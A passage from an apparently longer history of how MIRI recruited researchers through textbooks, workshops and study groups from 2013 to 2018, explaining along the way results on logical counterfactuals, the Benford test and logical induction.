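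Soares finished five textbooks: *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, *Naïve Set Theory*, *Computability and Logic*, and two, on cognitive science and on biases in human judgment, that turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research. He also read the first halves of *Model Theory* and *The Logic of Provability*, which covers the mathematics behind Löb's theorem. He worked through MIRI's papers as well and summarized two of them, on truth in probabilistic logic and on tiling agents.

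He had more background than this might suggest. His only university mathematics outside computer science was multivariable calculus and real analysis, but he had been two years ahead in school mathematics and had won regional competitions. He had also taught himself the programming language Haskell and looked into type theory, which is close to logic.

Soares found *Model Theory* very hard. The subject is the relation between formal sentences and the mathematical structures in which they are true, and he had started it without practicing ordinary logic first because the two easier books before it had left him overconfident. In *On learning difficult things* (2013), written about ten weeks in, he described reading each chapter three times. On the first pass he could check every step of a proof without understanding what was going on. On the second he understood what the theorems said, but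 their order still seemed random. On the third he finally saw why anyone would want to prove them. He spent only 30 to 50 percent of his planned study time actually studying, compared with perhaps 80 percent normally.

Silly mistakes, such as misreading a symbol, accounted for most of his lost time, and somebody looking over his shoulder could have corrected them in seconds. Asking strangers online was awkward because he first had to explain the whole context. His main advice was to study with a friend, who doesn't need to know more but will misunderstand different things. He had studied alone because nobody he knew had the time or patience to read along. A local study group would have solved this problem, and MIRI announced MIRIx about five months after he finished.

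Under the strain, Soares lost a little weight, ground his teeth in his sleep, and let his work at Google slip from "exemplary" to "good". He still insisted that the whole thing was less difficult than people might think.

### What December added

MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of the December workshop and told him he could stay longer if things went well. He had spent the preceding weeks worrying that he would make a fool of himself. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein discover what became known as "Fallenstein's monster". By his own account, he had gone from professional programmer to contributor to mathematical logic in eighteen weeks.

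On paper, Soares would have looked like a programmer with two relevant mathematics courses. But he had been posting reviews of the textbooks on LessWrong as he finished them, along with his summaries of MIRI's papers, so anyone at MIRI who read the forum could already see that he learned fast and wrote clearly. He acknowledged that showing his competence and drive "to the right people" had played a part in his success. The workshop let MIRI see whether he could apply a subject he had just learned to an unsolved problem, which was hard to judge from a book review.

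MIRI had a particular reason to value a researcher like Soares who could explain its work in writing without help. Its paper on tiling agents had taken about two months of researchers' time to produce, and Muehlhauser was so short of that time that he had tried having Yudkowsky describe a problem in a Facebook group for other people to turn into readable posts. In the announcement, MIRI named writing as one of the ways Soares had shown his ability.

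Early in January, MIRI made Soares a research associate, which then meant an unpaid collaborator. He planned to keep his job at Google and continue donating. When a reader asked whether he should work for MIRI instead, Soares answered that he should certainly not be at the top of the list if MIRI ever began to support new full-time researchers. He was on the staff by April 1.

### From research into management

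The new researchers changed how MIRI spent 2014. According to its *2014 review* (2015), MIRI held only one research workshop that year, partly so that staff could write up existing results. It released 14 technical papers and reports, up from ten in 2013, most of which were very short. Soares counted twelve papers of his own from his first year, nine of them as the main author. MIRI's count excludes some papers it had not yet announced, so the two counts differ slightly in coverage, but he evidently contributed to a large share of the output. He and Fallenstein were already writing several papers together when MIRI announced their jobs, and by December they had produced the agenda that defined the field.

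In 2014 Soares also replaced Helm's list, the page that had brought him to MIRI, with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. MIRI described the guide as an outline of its current research that recommended both textbooks and papers, so readers could get from the prerequisites to the open problems without having to find the papers themselves. Even so, Muehlhauser thought the research program had grown less that year than he had wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts.

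On June 1, 2015, less than two years after opening the first of his textbooks, Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. Making a researcher the director was an odd choice for an organization so short of researchers. But Soares had himself come in through the forum, the courses page and a workshop, and in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* (2015), he named growing the research team as one of his main priorities. He also announced that Jessica Taylor, who had attended the April 2013 workshop, would start full-time in August.

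Soares's interests extended beyond mathematics. That June, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked him which part of reducing existential risk people neglected most. He named policy work and international coordination, because somebody also has to make sure that an aligned AI is the one that gets built, and an arms race between countries would make that much harder. He later became MIRI's president and took part in the decision to end the agent foundations team in 2024.

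Fallenstein stayed in research. In 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed her role only as "Research" and Soares's as president and board member. The first two people hired through the workshops had therefore both stayed on MIRI's staff for twelve years. It is harder to tell whether Fallenstein also stayed in agent foundations. MIRI had stopped publishing much of its research by 2019 and has closed its agent foundations team, so "Research" could cover many things.

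### Who could take this route

Neither hire clearly shows a workshop finding someone new. Fallenstein was already working on these problems in public, so she was more a known contributor who got a job than a recruit. Soares was a recruit, but his first sustained contact with the research came from the papers and the courses page, months before he met anyone at a workshop. The courses page, which cost MIRI very little, deserves at least as much credit for recruiting him as the workshops do.

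MIRI probably changed what Soares did with his life. He had already decided to help, and he wrote that he would have donated part of his salary permanently if that had been the most useful thing he could do. Without a list of what to learn and a place to try it out, he might well have stayed at Google and kept donating. It is harder to guess what Fallenstein would have done. She could presumably have gone on posting results without pay, as Dai and Slepnev did, but she would have had less time.

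The route favored people who already read LessWrong. Soares came across the problem there, and both he and Fallenstein showed what they could do on the forum before MIRI had to spend anything on them. An equally able logician who had never heard of LessWrong would have had to apply without such a record.

It also favored people with a lot of free time. Soares had a good salary, lived with two close friends who kept him company between chapters, and was doing well enough at work that he could let his performance slip a little. He had spent most of his evenings on his own projects for years, so he mainly had to swap one hobby for another. Someone with small children or a second job could not have found 30 to 40 hours a week, however good they were at logic. Soares warned readers that he was only one person and that his methods might not work for them.

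People treated his story as a model anyway. Five years later, the LessWrong post *Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019* asked what would have happened if Soares had discovered the forum that year. Its author acknowledged that Soares might be an outlier, but chose him because he had documented his path so openly. The author could find no new mathematician among MIRI's hires since mid-2017, and guessed that the growth of AI safety had given MIRI more candidates while its demand for mathematicians had fallen. One reader with a background similar to Soares's replied that they had found his story soon after discovering LessWrong in 2018. They had concluded that MIRI was full and decided to get a mathematics degree instead.

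## The three-day introductory workshops of 2015 and their successors

By mid-2014 MIRI had decided that newcomers needed something gentler than a week-long research workshop, but it did not yet have many newcomers. This changed after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the risk from AI that surpasses people. In January 2015 the newly founded Future of Life Institute gathered leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico. Soares recalled in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that he arrived ready to argue that the risk was serious and found that most people there already agreed. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. MIRI's share included $250,000 over three years. Bensinger (2015) reported in *July 2015 Newsletter* that this would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years.

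MIRI held six introductory workshops in Berkeley between May and August 2015. Each lasted three days and covered one topic: decision theory three times, logical uncertainty twice, and once the problem of trusting a smarter successor, which MIRI called Vingean reflection. Soares wanted them to ease what he called the talent bottleneck. By the time MIRI published its *2014 in review*, about 25 researchers had said they were interested and available.

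Fallenstein, Soares, Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire, whom MIRI had hired that March, attended all six workshops. This was a large commitment for an organization with three researchers and a director, but it gave each workshop four staff members for five to seven guests.

### Forty guests

MIRI's lists for the six workshops contain 40 outside participants, none of whom attended more than one. Twenty-eight were at universities or research institutes, including three each from UCLA and Oxford. Eight worked for companies such as Twitter, Google and Ericsson, three were independent, and one was with the Israel Defense Forces.

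Five of the 40, including Abram Demski, had already attended a workshop in 2013. The other 35 slightly outnumbered the 31 first-time participants of 2013, and MIRI reached them in only four months. However, they had three days with the problems, while most newcomers in 2013 had a week.

Participants could start a project in three days but rarely finish it, so they needed somewhere to continue. MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 as a public place for partial results. That year, according to MIRI (2016), its researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there. After the workshops, participants could keep debating with the people they had met, and MIRI could see who was still producing ideas a month later.

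### The proof-length conjecture

The best example is a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant proposed at the first workshop, on May 4–6. Garrabrant was a mathematician at UCLA who was already working on logical uncertainty with a local study group. His conjecture concerned what it means in decision theory to say what would happen if an agent took a given action. As with the five- and ten-dollar bills, one can prove contradictory things about an action that the agent will not take, for instance that it would bring $10 and that it would bring nothing. A theory of logical counterfactuals has to explain why only one of these answers is right.

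Garrabrant's idea was to compare the lengths of the proofs. The sensible answer should follow quickly from a description of the situation. To reach the silly answer, one first has to prove that the agent will not take the action, which may mean tracing its whole calculation. He therefore conjectured:

If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → not-ψ, then ψ would have happened if φ had been true.

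He deliberately left this informal. Nobody could define "what would have happened", since a definition would have solved many of the open problems, and "much shorter" could be taken to mean half as long. Most participants thought the conjecture had to be wrong, and after repeatedly failing to find a counterexample, they named it the Trolljecture.

Another participant suggested testing such proposals against three axioms for causal counterfactuals that Galles and Pearl had published in 1998. *Provability counterfactuals vs three*, a blog post from August 2015, applies the test to a simpler proposal, in which ψ would follow from φ whenever φ → ψ has a proof of any length. It finds that two of the axioms always hold. One is that whatever one supposes is true under that supposition, and the other is that nothing changes if one also supposes something that would have been true anyway.

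The remaining axiom, reversibility, is harder to satisfy. It says that if x and w together would bring about y, and x and y together would bring about w, then x alone would bring about y. But two friends who will each come to a party if the other does may both stay away. The blogger had told the workshop that reversibility failed, but later showed that it holds if one can prove that x implies at least one of y and w, which in the example means that at least one friend is sure to come. The blogger also mistakenly claimed that reversibility holds only under this condition. It also holds trivially whenever one of its two assumptions has no proof.

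### Two refutations

Sam Eisenstat, who worked at Twitter and had been at the same workshop, found a counterexample and posted it as a comment under Garrabrant's conjecture on the forum. Fallenstein questioned a step in the argument and pointed out a similar example of her own. Eisenstat filled the gap, then wrote up a simpler version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

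In this version, an agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent searches for a proof in PA that it gets 10 if it takes action 1. If there is such a proof it takes action 1, and otherwise it takes action 2. Assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA is consistent, the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. Yet one can prove in PA that it would get 0:

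1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, because action 1 would otherwise pay 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
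5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.
6. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

PA does not prove the opposite. It cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would find its proof, take action 1 and get 0. By Garrabrant's test, then, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. In fact, the agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5.

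The conjecture compares two proofs, but here there is only one. Eisenstat therefore limited the agent to searching for proofs up to a certain length, which ensures that both statements have proofs. The proof of the wrong answer is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof of the right answer must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

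Eisenstat attributed the problem to reasoning backward from the action to the search that caused it. Someone who imagines pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not conclude that a storm would be coming. The standard way to reason about causes is to cut an event off from whatever normally produces it and follow only its effects. Eisenstat observed that nobody yet had a good way to do this for logical statements.

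At the last of the six workshops, in late August, LaVictoire discussed the problem with Jonathan Lee, from Cambridge, and Holger Dell, from Saarland University, and they found a repair. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* explains that one first adds the facts that should stay fixed as assumptions. In Eisenstat's example, one assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Together with PA, these assumptions are contradictory, so every statement can be proved from them, but some statements have much shorter proofs than others. The proof that the agent gets 10 follows directly from the rules, whereas the proof that it gets 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. LaVictoire compared this to a mathematician who can reason fairly sensibly about what would be true if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because it takes a long proof to reach the contradiction.

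LaVictoire was not very confident in the new version, but hoped that a counterexample would at least be instructive. Eisenstat refuted it as well. He later said his second counterexample was not deep, since it is easy to produce statements that are difficult to evaluate. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because a proof can be long for reasons unrelated to cause and effect. MIRI rejected proof length as a basis for counterfactuals, but still gave the idea some thought. *Counterfactual Induction* revived it in a more elaborate form, with a generalized kind of probability for impossible worlds.

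The first counterexample has been more useful than the conjecture. *Troll Bridge*, which attributes all of its results to Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent uses Löb's theorem to prove that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses, even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion and gain ten points by crossing safely. An agent that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

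A commenter thought this reasoning was completely reasonable, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it should not cross. The reply was that a chess player must work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move because she has already assumed that playing it would be mad. The reply seems right about counterfactuals, though its author conceded that the bridge might be too hard a test.

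### Who was hired

In September 2015 MIRI (2015) announced that it was hiring Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász as full-time researchers, thanks to the summer workshops and a fundraiser that brought in $629,123. In a later review, MIRI credited both offers to the workshops and that summer's fellows program. Garrabrant started in December.

Bárász had already been one of the four participants in MIRI's first workshop, in 2012. He is not on any of the six lists for 2015, so he presumably attended the fellows program. In mid-2016 MIRI still said he planned to join at a future date, and it does not seem to have announced that he ever started.

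MIRI's other full-time research hires of 2015 were LaVictoire in March, Jessica Taylor in August and Andrew Critch in September. All three had attended the April 2013 workshop. LaVictoire joined the staff before the first introductory workshop. By July, with two of the six workshops still to come, two more researchers, probably Taylor and Critch, had agreed to start in late summer. Critch had also co-founded CFAR, so MIRI would probably have known him without a workshop. Soares moved out of research that year, but the team still grew from three people to six, mostly by adding people MIRI had known for at least two years.

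Eisenstat took longer to join MIRI, which announced at the end of March 2017 that it had hired him and Marcello Herreshoff, a longtime collaborator, both from Google. Eisenstat already knew the research before he attended his first MIRI workshop, less than two years earlier. In February 2015 he was running a MIRIx group at the University of Waterloo. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) includes his conjecture about one of Fallenstein's proposals for logical uncertainty. In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) told the group that he was also interested in logical counterfactuals, the subject on which he refuted Garrabrant that spring.

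MIRI gained two full-time researchers from the 35 first-timers. Both had attended the first workshop, and both had come to it from study groups. By comparison, MIRI had hired five of the 31 first-timers of 2013 by the end of 2015. The people most drawn to these problems had perhaps already come in 2013. Three days also gave MIRI less time to judge a stranger. MIRI may still have learned enough about Garrabrant and Eisenstat, because they continued their exchange in public after the workshop.

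The workshops also had smaller benefits. MIRI began paying research associates that year, including Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who had attended the May workshop on logical uncertainty and produced what MIRI called a large separate body of work on the subject. Jan Leike, a guest in June who had also been at the 2013 Oxford workshop, wrote a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein on a longstanding problem in game theory. The problem is that players can learn to predict one another only if each assigns some probability to what the others will actually do, but a player who considers many possible opponents tends to be more complicated than any of them. The paper's solution used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed earlier to let agents reason about others as powerful as themselves without the usual paradoxes.

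### A different audience

Starting in 2016, MIRI ran fewer events for people new to agent foundations. The figures below come from MIRI's lists, and "outside MIRI" means people listed with another affiliation or none.

| Dates | Subject | People | Outside MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1–3, 2016 | Self-reference, type theory and formal verification | 8 | 6 |
| May 28–June 17, 2016 | Four workshops within the colloquium series | 14 to 20 at each | Not listed by name |
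| August 26–28, 2016 | Machine learning and AI safety | 11 | 8 |
| October 21–23, 2016 | The same | 8 | 3 |
| November 11–13, 2016 | Logic, probability and reflection | 13 | 7 |
| December 1–3, 2016 | Machine learning and AI safety | 10 | 5 |
| March 25–26, 2017 | Agent foundations, for newcomers | 11 | 9 |
| April 1–2, 2017 | Machine learning and AI safety | Unknown | Unknown |
| November 18–19, 2017 | Agent foundations and Christiano's research | 10 | 6 |
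| July 20–22, 2018 | Foundations and open problems, for interns | 13 | 6 |

The April 2016 workshop followed up on a result by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who had both attended the 2013 Oxford workshop. Using a program that checks mathematical proofs, they showed that one can specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that no system can keep passing a task down the chain forever. This was a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle. Kumar attended the 2016 workshop, as did Jason Gross and Nathaniel Thomas, who had both been guests in 2015.

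The colloquium series was MIRI's largest event of these years. MIRI held it with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute over 22 days in May and June 2016, with talks during the week and workshops mostly at weekends. People could apply for any part of the program and propose their own talks. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, though only about 15 were there on a typical day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The 17 talks included one on provably beneficial machines by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook.

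These researchers were established and already had their own approaches to AI safety. The workshops covered how to make AI systems transparent, make them fail gracefully, and specify what people want from them, as well as how agents should deal with their environment and with one another. Most were not about agent foundations. The workshop on specifying preferences attracted the most interest. Some participants built small test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for training AI agents, on topics such as whether people can interrupt a system. Others made progress on logical counterfactuals. Attendees liked the event but would have preferred more structure, and MIRI decided to return to shorter, more focused workshops.

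By then MIRI had a second agenda, led by Taylor, on the alignment of machine learning systems. MIRI had made only limited progress in 2015 on designing an AI that lets people correct it, and planned to return to such problems under this agenda. At the machine learning workshops, which were part of the same effort, participants looked for ways to discourage an AI from causing side effects, and for a formal account of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The 2015 workshops had introduced four of these participants to agent foundations and led them to this further work with MIRI on a different subject: Victoria Krakovna, János Kramár and Jelena Luketina, who came in August, and Sarah Constantin, who came in October.

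The March 2017 weekend workshop was the closest successor to the introductory workshops. MIRI meant it for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked much with MIRI, but it lasted two days instead of three and covered the whole agenda instead of one topic. Eisenstat attended less than a week before MIRI announced that it had hired him. Seven of the other participants had not appeared on an earlier participant list.

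The November 2017 workshop was for people who needed no introduction, including Christiano, by then at OpenAI, and Wei Dai. Critch appears on its list under UC Berkeley and Taylor as independent, so at least two of the four researchers MIRI had hired in 2015 were no longer on its staff. (MIRI's page gives the same ten names for the machine learning workshop of April 2017, evidently by mistake.)

In July 2018 MIRI brought together seven of its own research interns, five from UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one person without an affiliation. Nearly all of them therefore already had a place in the field when they arrived. One of the MIRI interns, Alex Appel, had first appeared on a workshop list at the newcomers' weekend in March 2017.

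## The Los Angeles study group and the path to logical induction

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at UCLA, published his first LessWrong post in June 2013, on how to combine different probabilities for the same event. This matters for logical uncertainty because a reasoner may give separate probabilities to two statements before noticing that they are equivalent. He then developed a proposal for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and in December he described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at the local LessWrong meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Demski was right, and Demski's version was better.

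Garrabrant thought he had been very lucky, because Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski, of the University of Southern California, had published his proposal in 2012 and attended a MIRI workshop in 2013. Garrabrant had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, and later said this was because he was "dumb".

### Nine people in Playa Vista

In the spring of 2014 the two of them and a few others from the meetup decided to run one-day events modeled on MIRI's workshops. They first called these "mini MIRI workshops" or something similar. MIRI asked them to stop, because people would assume MIRI was in charge, and suggested "MIRIx", after the independently organized TEDx conferences. By June the group was calling itself MIRIxLosAngeles, and MIRI had opened the arrangement to groups elsewhere.

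The first session, on Saturday, April 26, was held at a University of Southern California institute in Playa Vista and was open to anyone. According to Garrabrant's *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, nine people attended, and two more would have come on another date. They worked from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., and then MIRI paid for dinner. The group set up an email list and planned to meet on the first Saturday of every month from June, though the June meeting had already been moved to the second Saturday.

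According to Garrabrant, the group spent most of its time on how to assign consistent probabilities to logical sentences, including Demski's proposal and ways to repair inconsistent probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of three statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Someone who is certain of the first two and rejects the third has the probabilities (1, 1, 0), which add up to 2. If these numbers are treated as a point in space, the consistent assignments lie on a plane, and moving the point to the nearest place on that plane makes the numbers add up to 1. The group hoped to do this for all logical sentences at once, starting with a probability of one half for each.

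Garrabrant spent most of the next day writing this up before he saw that it didn't work. The point on the plane nearest to (1, 1, 0) is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and a probability cannot be negative. A reader suggested moving only to points on the plane with no negative coordinates. But Garrabrant wanted to reach the answer through small local corrections, and could not see how to do that with this restriction.

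Another participant remembered the group spending equal time on inconsistent probabilities, Demski's proposal, and the search for a notion of truth that would get around Löb's theorem, so about two thirds of the time went to Garrabrant's subject. The hosts continued working on inconsistent probabilities for another seven hours after the official end. This participant knew little mathematics and called the others "madmen" who never took a break, but went home excited about the subject and hoped to read some of the papers before the next meeting.

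The day's research led to a dead end. One unproductive Saturday matters little to a group that meets monthly, but most participants in MIRI's own workshops came once and had a week or less to show what they could do.

### A test with a known answer

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They explained Garrabrant's original proposal, which they had already given up on. The conversation turned to what probability to assign to a very late digit being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project for the Los Angeles group, which he called the Benford test.

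Benford's law says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the digit d should come first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. Powers of 3 provably follow this law in the long run, and six of the first 20 begin with a 1. The reason is that a number begins with a 1 when the part of its base-10 logarithm after the decimal point is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds the same amount to the logarithm, and over time these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

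In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and they think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. The digit isn't random, but someone who must quickly estimate the probability that it is a 1, and knows no better pattern, can only reasonably answer log₁₀(2), or about 30.1 percent. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its answers approach this figure as the numbers get larger.

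One could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the generalized test requires the right probability for every sequence of statements that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. A sequence qualifies if no short, fast program can pick out a subsequence in which the share of true statements differs from the overall share by more than chance would allow.

The group failed to pass this test for about six months, until Garrabrant found an algorithm in March 2015. The basic idea is to look at similar statements whose truth is already known and count how many are true. The trouble is that a statement belongs to a great many groups, and one can usually find some odd group in which nearly everything happens to be true. The algorithm therefore compares groups. For each candidate probability P, it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that each pick out a group containing the statement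 in question. It then looks at the statements that belong to both groups and calculates

max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

Here Q is the number of these statements it has had time to settle, F is the fraction of those that it could prove, and K is the length of a program in bits. For every Y, it finds the X that makes the result smallest. It then chooses the P that makes the largest of these minimums as small as possible.

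This resembles an argument between two people. One objects to P by naming a group of statements, Y, that P seems to fit badly. The other defends P by naming a group, X, such that P fits the statements that are in both X and Y. An objection or defense is weaker if its group is complicated, and a misfit counts for more when it involves more statements.

Suppose that 30.1 percent of the first-digit statements are true, and that nobody can quickly pick out a subgroup with a different rate. If P is 30.1 percent, the defender can always name the first-digit statements. Whatever group the objector named, its overlap with them is about 30.1 percent true, so the result stays below a fixed limit. If P is 40 percent, the objector can name the first-digit statements. Every defense then leaves a gap of about ten percentage points, which becomes more damaging as the number of statements grows. Making X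 longer and longer would not help, because its length counts too. The algorithm must therefore settle on 30.1 percent.

The proof covers the generalized test. For the original test, one must also assume that the first digits of these enormous numbers have no hidden pattern. This is plausible, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove it.

The algorithm also gives each sentence only one probability and never revises it. Testing whether its probabilities for a statement converge therefore means following a series of equivalent sentences that come later in the list: "not not" the statement, "not not not not" the statement, and so on. These probabilities approach 1 if the statement has a proof and 0 if it has a disproof. Nobody knew whether they converge when the statement has neither. Nor did anyone know whether an algorithm could pass the test and also end up with consistent probabilities,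 so that the probability of A always equals the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B".

Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd of UCLA wrote the paper with Demski, Joanna Garrabrant and George Koleszarik. MIRI supported the research, and a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted the paper.

### From contractor to staff

Garrabrant thought his algorithm "really hacky and ugly" and expected writing it up to be a chore, so he asked Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to do it. MIRI made him a contractor instead. That May he attended his first MIRI workshop, which set aside time for writing posts for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, and he kept writing such posts to stay motivated. In July he attended the first summer fellows program. He joined MIRI full-time in December 2015, 20 months after the first meeting in Playa Vista.

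Demski took longer to join MIRI full-time. He and Garrabrant were both visiting researchers there in 2014 and paid research associates in 2015. By October 2016 Demski had agreed to become a full-time researcher. MIRI's list for the November 2017 workshop shows both men on its staff, and they later wrote *Embedded Agency* together.

Neither Demski nor Garrabrant fits the description of a recruit very well. Demski had published on logical uncertainty before he attended a MIRI workshop, and Garrabrant was working on it before the study group existed. They met through LessWrong. MIRI paid for some dinners, invited them to Berkeley, and then offered them money to continue. That seems to have been enough to turn a spare-time project into a career, at least for Garrabrant, since he went to MIRI with a result he didn't much want to write up.

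### Two halves of a problem

After the May workshop, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford algorithm might not even settle on a probability for a single sentence. Demski's older proposal settled on probabilities that were consistent with one another, but it did not pick up statistical patterns. Garrabrant decided to look for one algorithm that did both, hoping this would force him to find something less hacky.

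At the fellows program he defined an intermediate goal called inductive coherence. It requires that if a reasoner knows two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before it can tell which is false. He had no algorithm that achieved this, but a few months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's proposal did. In November he presented a cleaner way to pass the Benford test, using a collection of hypotheses, each of which could make no prediction on days when it had no useful one. In January 2016 he passed a harder version of the test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

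In its review of 2015, MIRI called this division of logical uncertainty into two parts probably its most important research advance of the year. But the solutions to the two parts seemed incompatible. One respected the logical relations between statements, while the other learned from observed frequencies.

Garrabrant found the connection in February, while walking to work. He imagined a gambler who starts with a limited amount of money, sees a reasoner's probabilities every day, and can bet against them at any time. One kind of gambler can get infinitely rich if the reasoner fails the Benford test, and another kind can if the reasoner's probabilities never become consistent. So a reasoner that no gambler can exploit in this way solves both problems.

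He told Demski and everyone at the office. That same day, he and Taylor worked out how to construct such a reasoner. They then spent six months tidying up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 to show why standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

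The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement to avoid such bets, and treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 60 percent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 60 cents. A slow mechanical process proves one theorem after another, and the reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

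A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days passed. The definition excludes traders with unlimited computing power because they could prove everything first and then buy whatever was true, which would make the test unfair.

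Take two statements about a program: that it outputs 0 on input 7, and that it outputs 1 on input 7. Suppose a share in each costs 60 cents. The trader can see without running the program that at most one of the statements is true, so he sells one share of each and collects $1.20.

| Program's output | Trader pays out | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Anything else | $0.00 | $1.20 |

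A single profit of 20 cents doesn't break the rule, but the trader can repeat the trade with the outputs for 8, 9, 10 and so on. If the two prices kept adding up to $1.20, his profits would grow forever without any risk. A logical inductor's prices for such pairs must therefore eventually add up to about $1 or less, even when the program takes far too long to run.

The Benford test is similar, except that the trader can lose individual bets. If shares in "the first digit is a 1" always cost 20 cents, he can keep buying them. About 30 percent will pay $1, so he makes an average of ten cents per share. He must keep his stakes small enough to survive a run of bad luck. Some shares will take an unimaginably long time to pay out, but the rule has no deadline.

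To set prices that withstand every efficient trader, the algorithm combines the traders into one large one, adding more of them over time and limiting how much each can lose. Each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined one could too, so preventing the combined trader from doing so is enough to prevent them all.

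Statements about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", are hard to price. At 40 cents this sentence is true, so a trader should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so a trader should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price. Taylor pointed out that one could require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. There must then be a price near 50 cents at which the trader neither buys nor sells, and the reasoner can choose that price. The truth definition from MIRI's first workshop had used a little vagueness to avoid a similar paradox.

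Many other properties follow from the same rule. If nobody can predict late digits of pi efficiently, a logical inductor learns to give each of them about a 10 percent chance of being a 7. It also learns what its own current beliefs are, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Earlier researchers had listed such requirements, some from 1950, and had usually met them a few at a time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, claims only that the rule captures "a portion of" good reasoning about logical facts.

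Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm wastes its resources, does not decide what to think about or what to do, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The summary of a talk in the University of Cambridge's *Logical Uncertainty* also describes the algorithm as unusable in practice. A logical inductor would still satisfy the rule if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense. The theory therefore describes what good reasoning eventually looks like, but it can't guarantee that an answer given on a particular day is right.

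All five authors had worked with MIRI as visitors or workshop participants before joining its staff. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, visited in 2014 and then became a research associate. Garrabrant had been arguing about the problem with Demski longer than with anyone else, but Demski was not an author.

### An unsupervised graduate student

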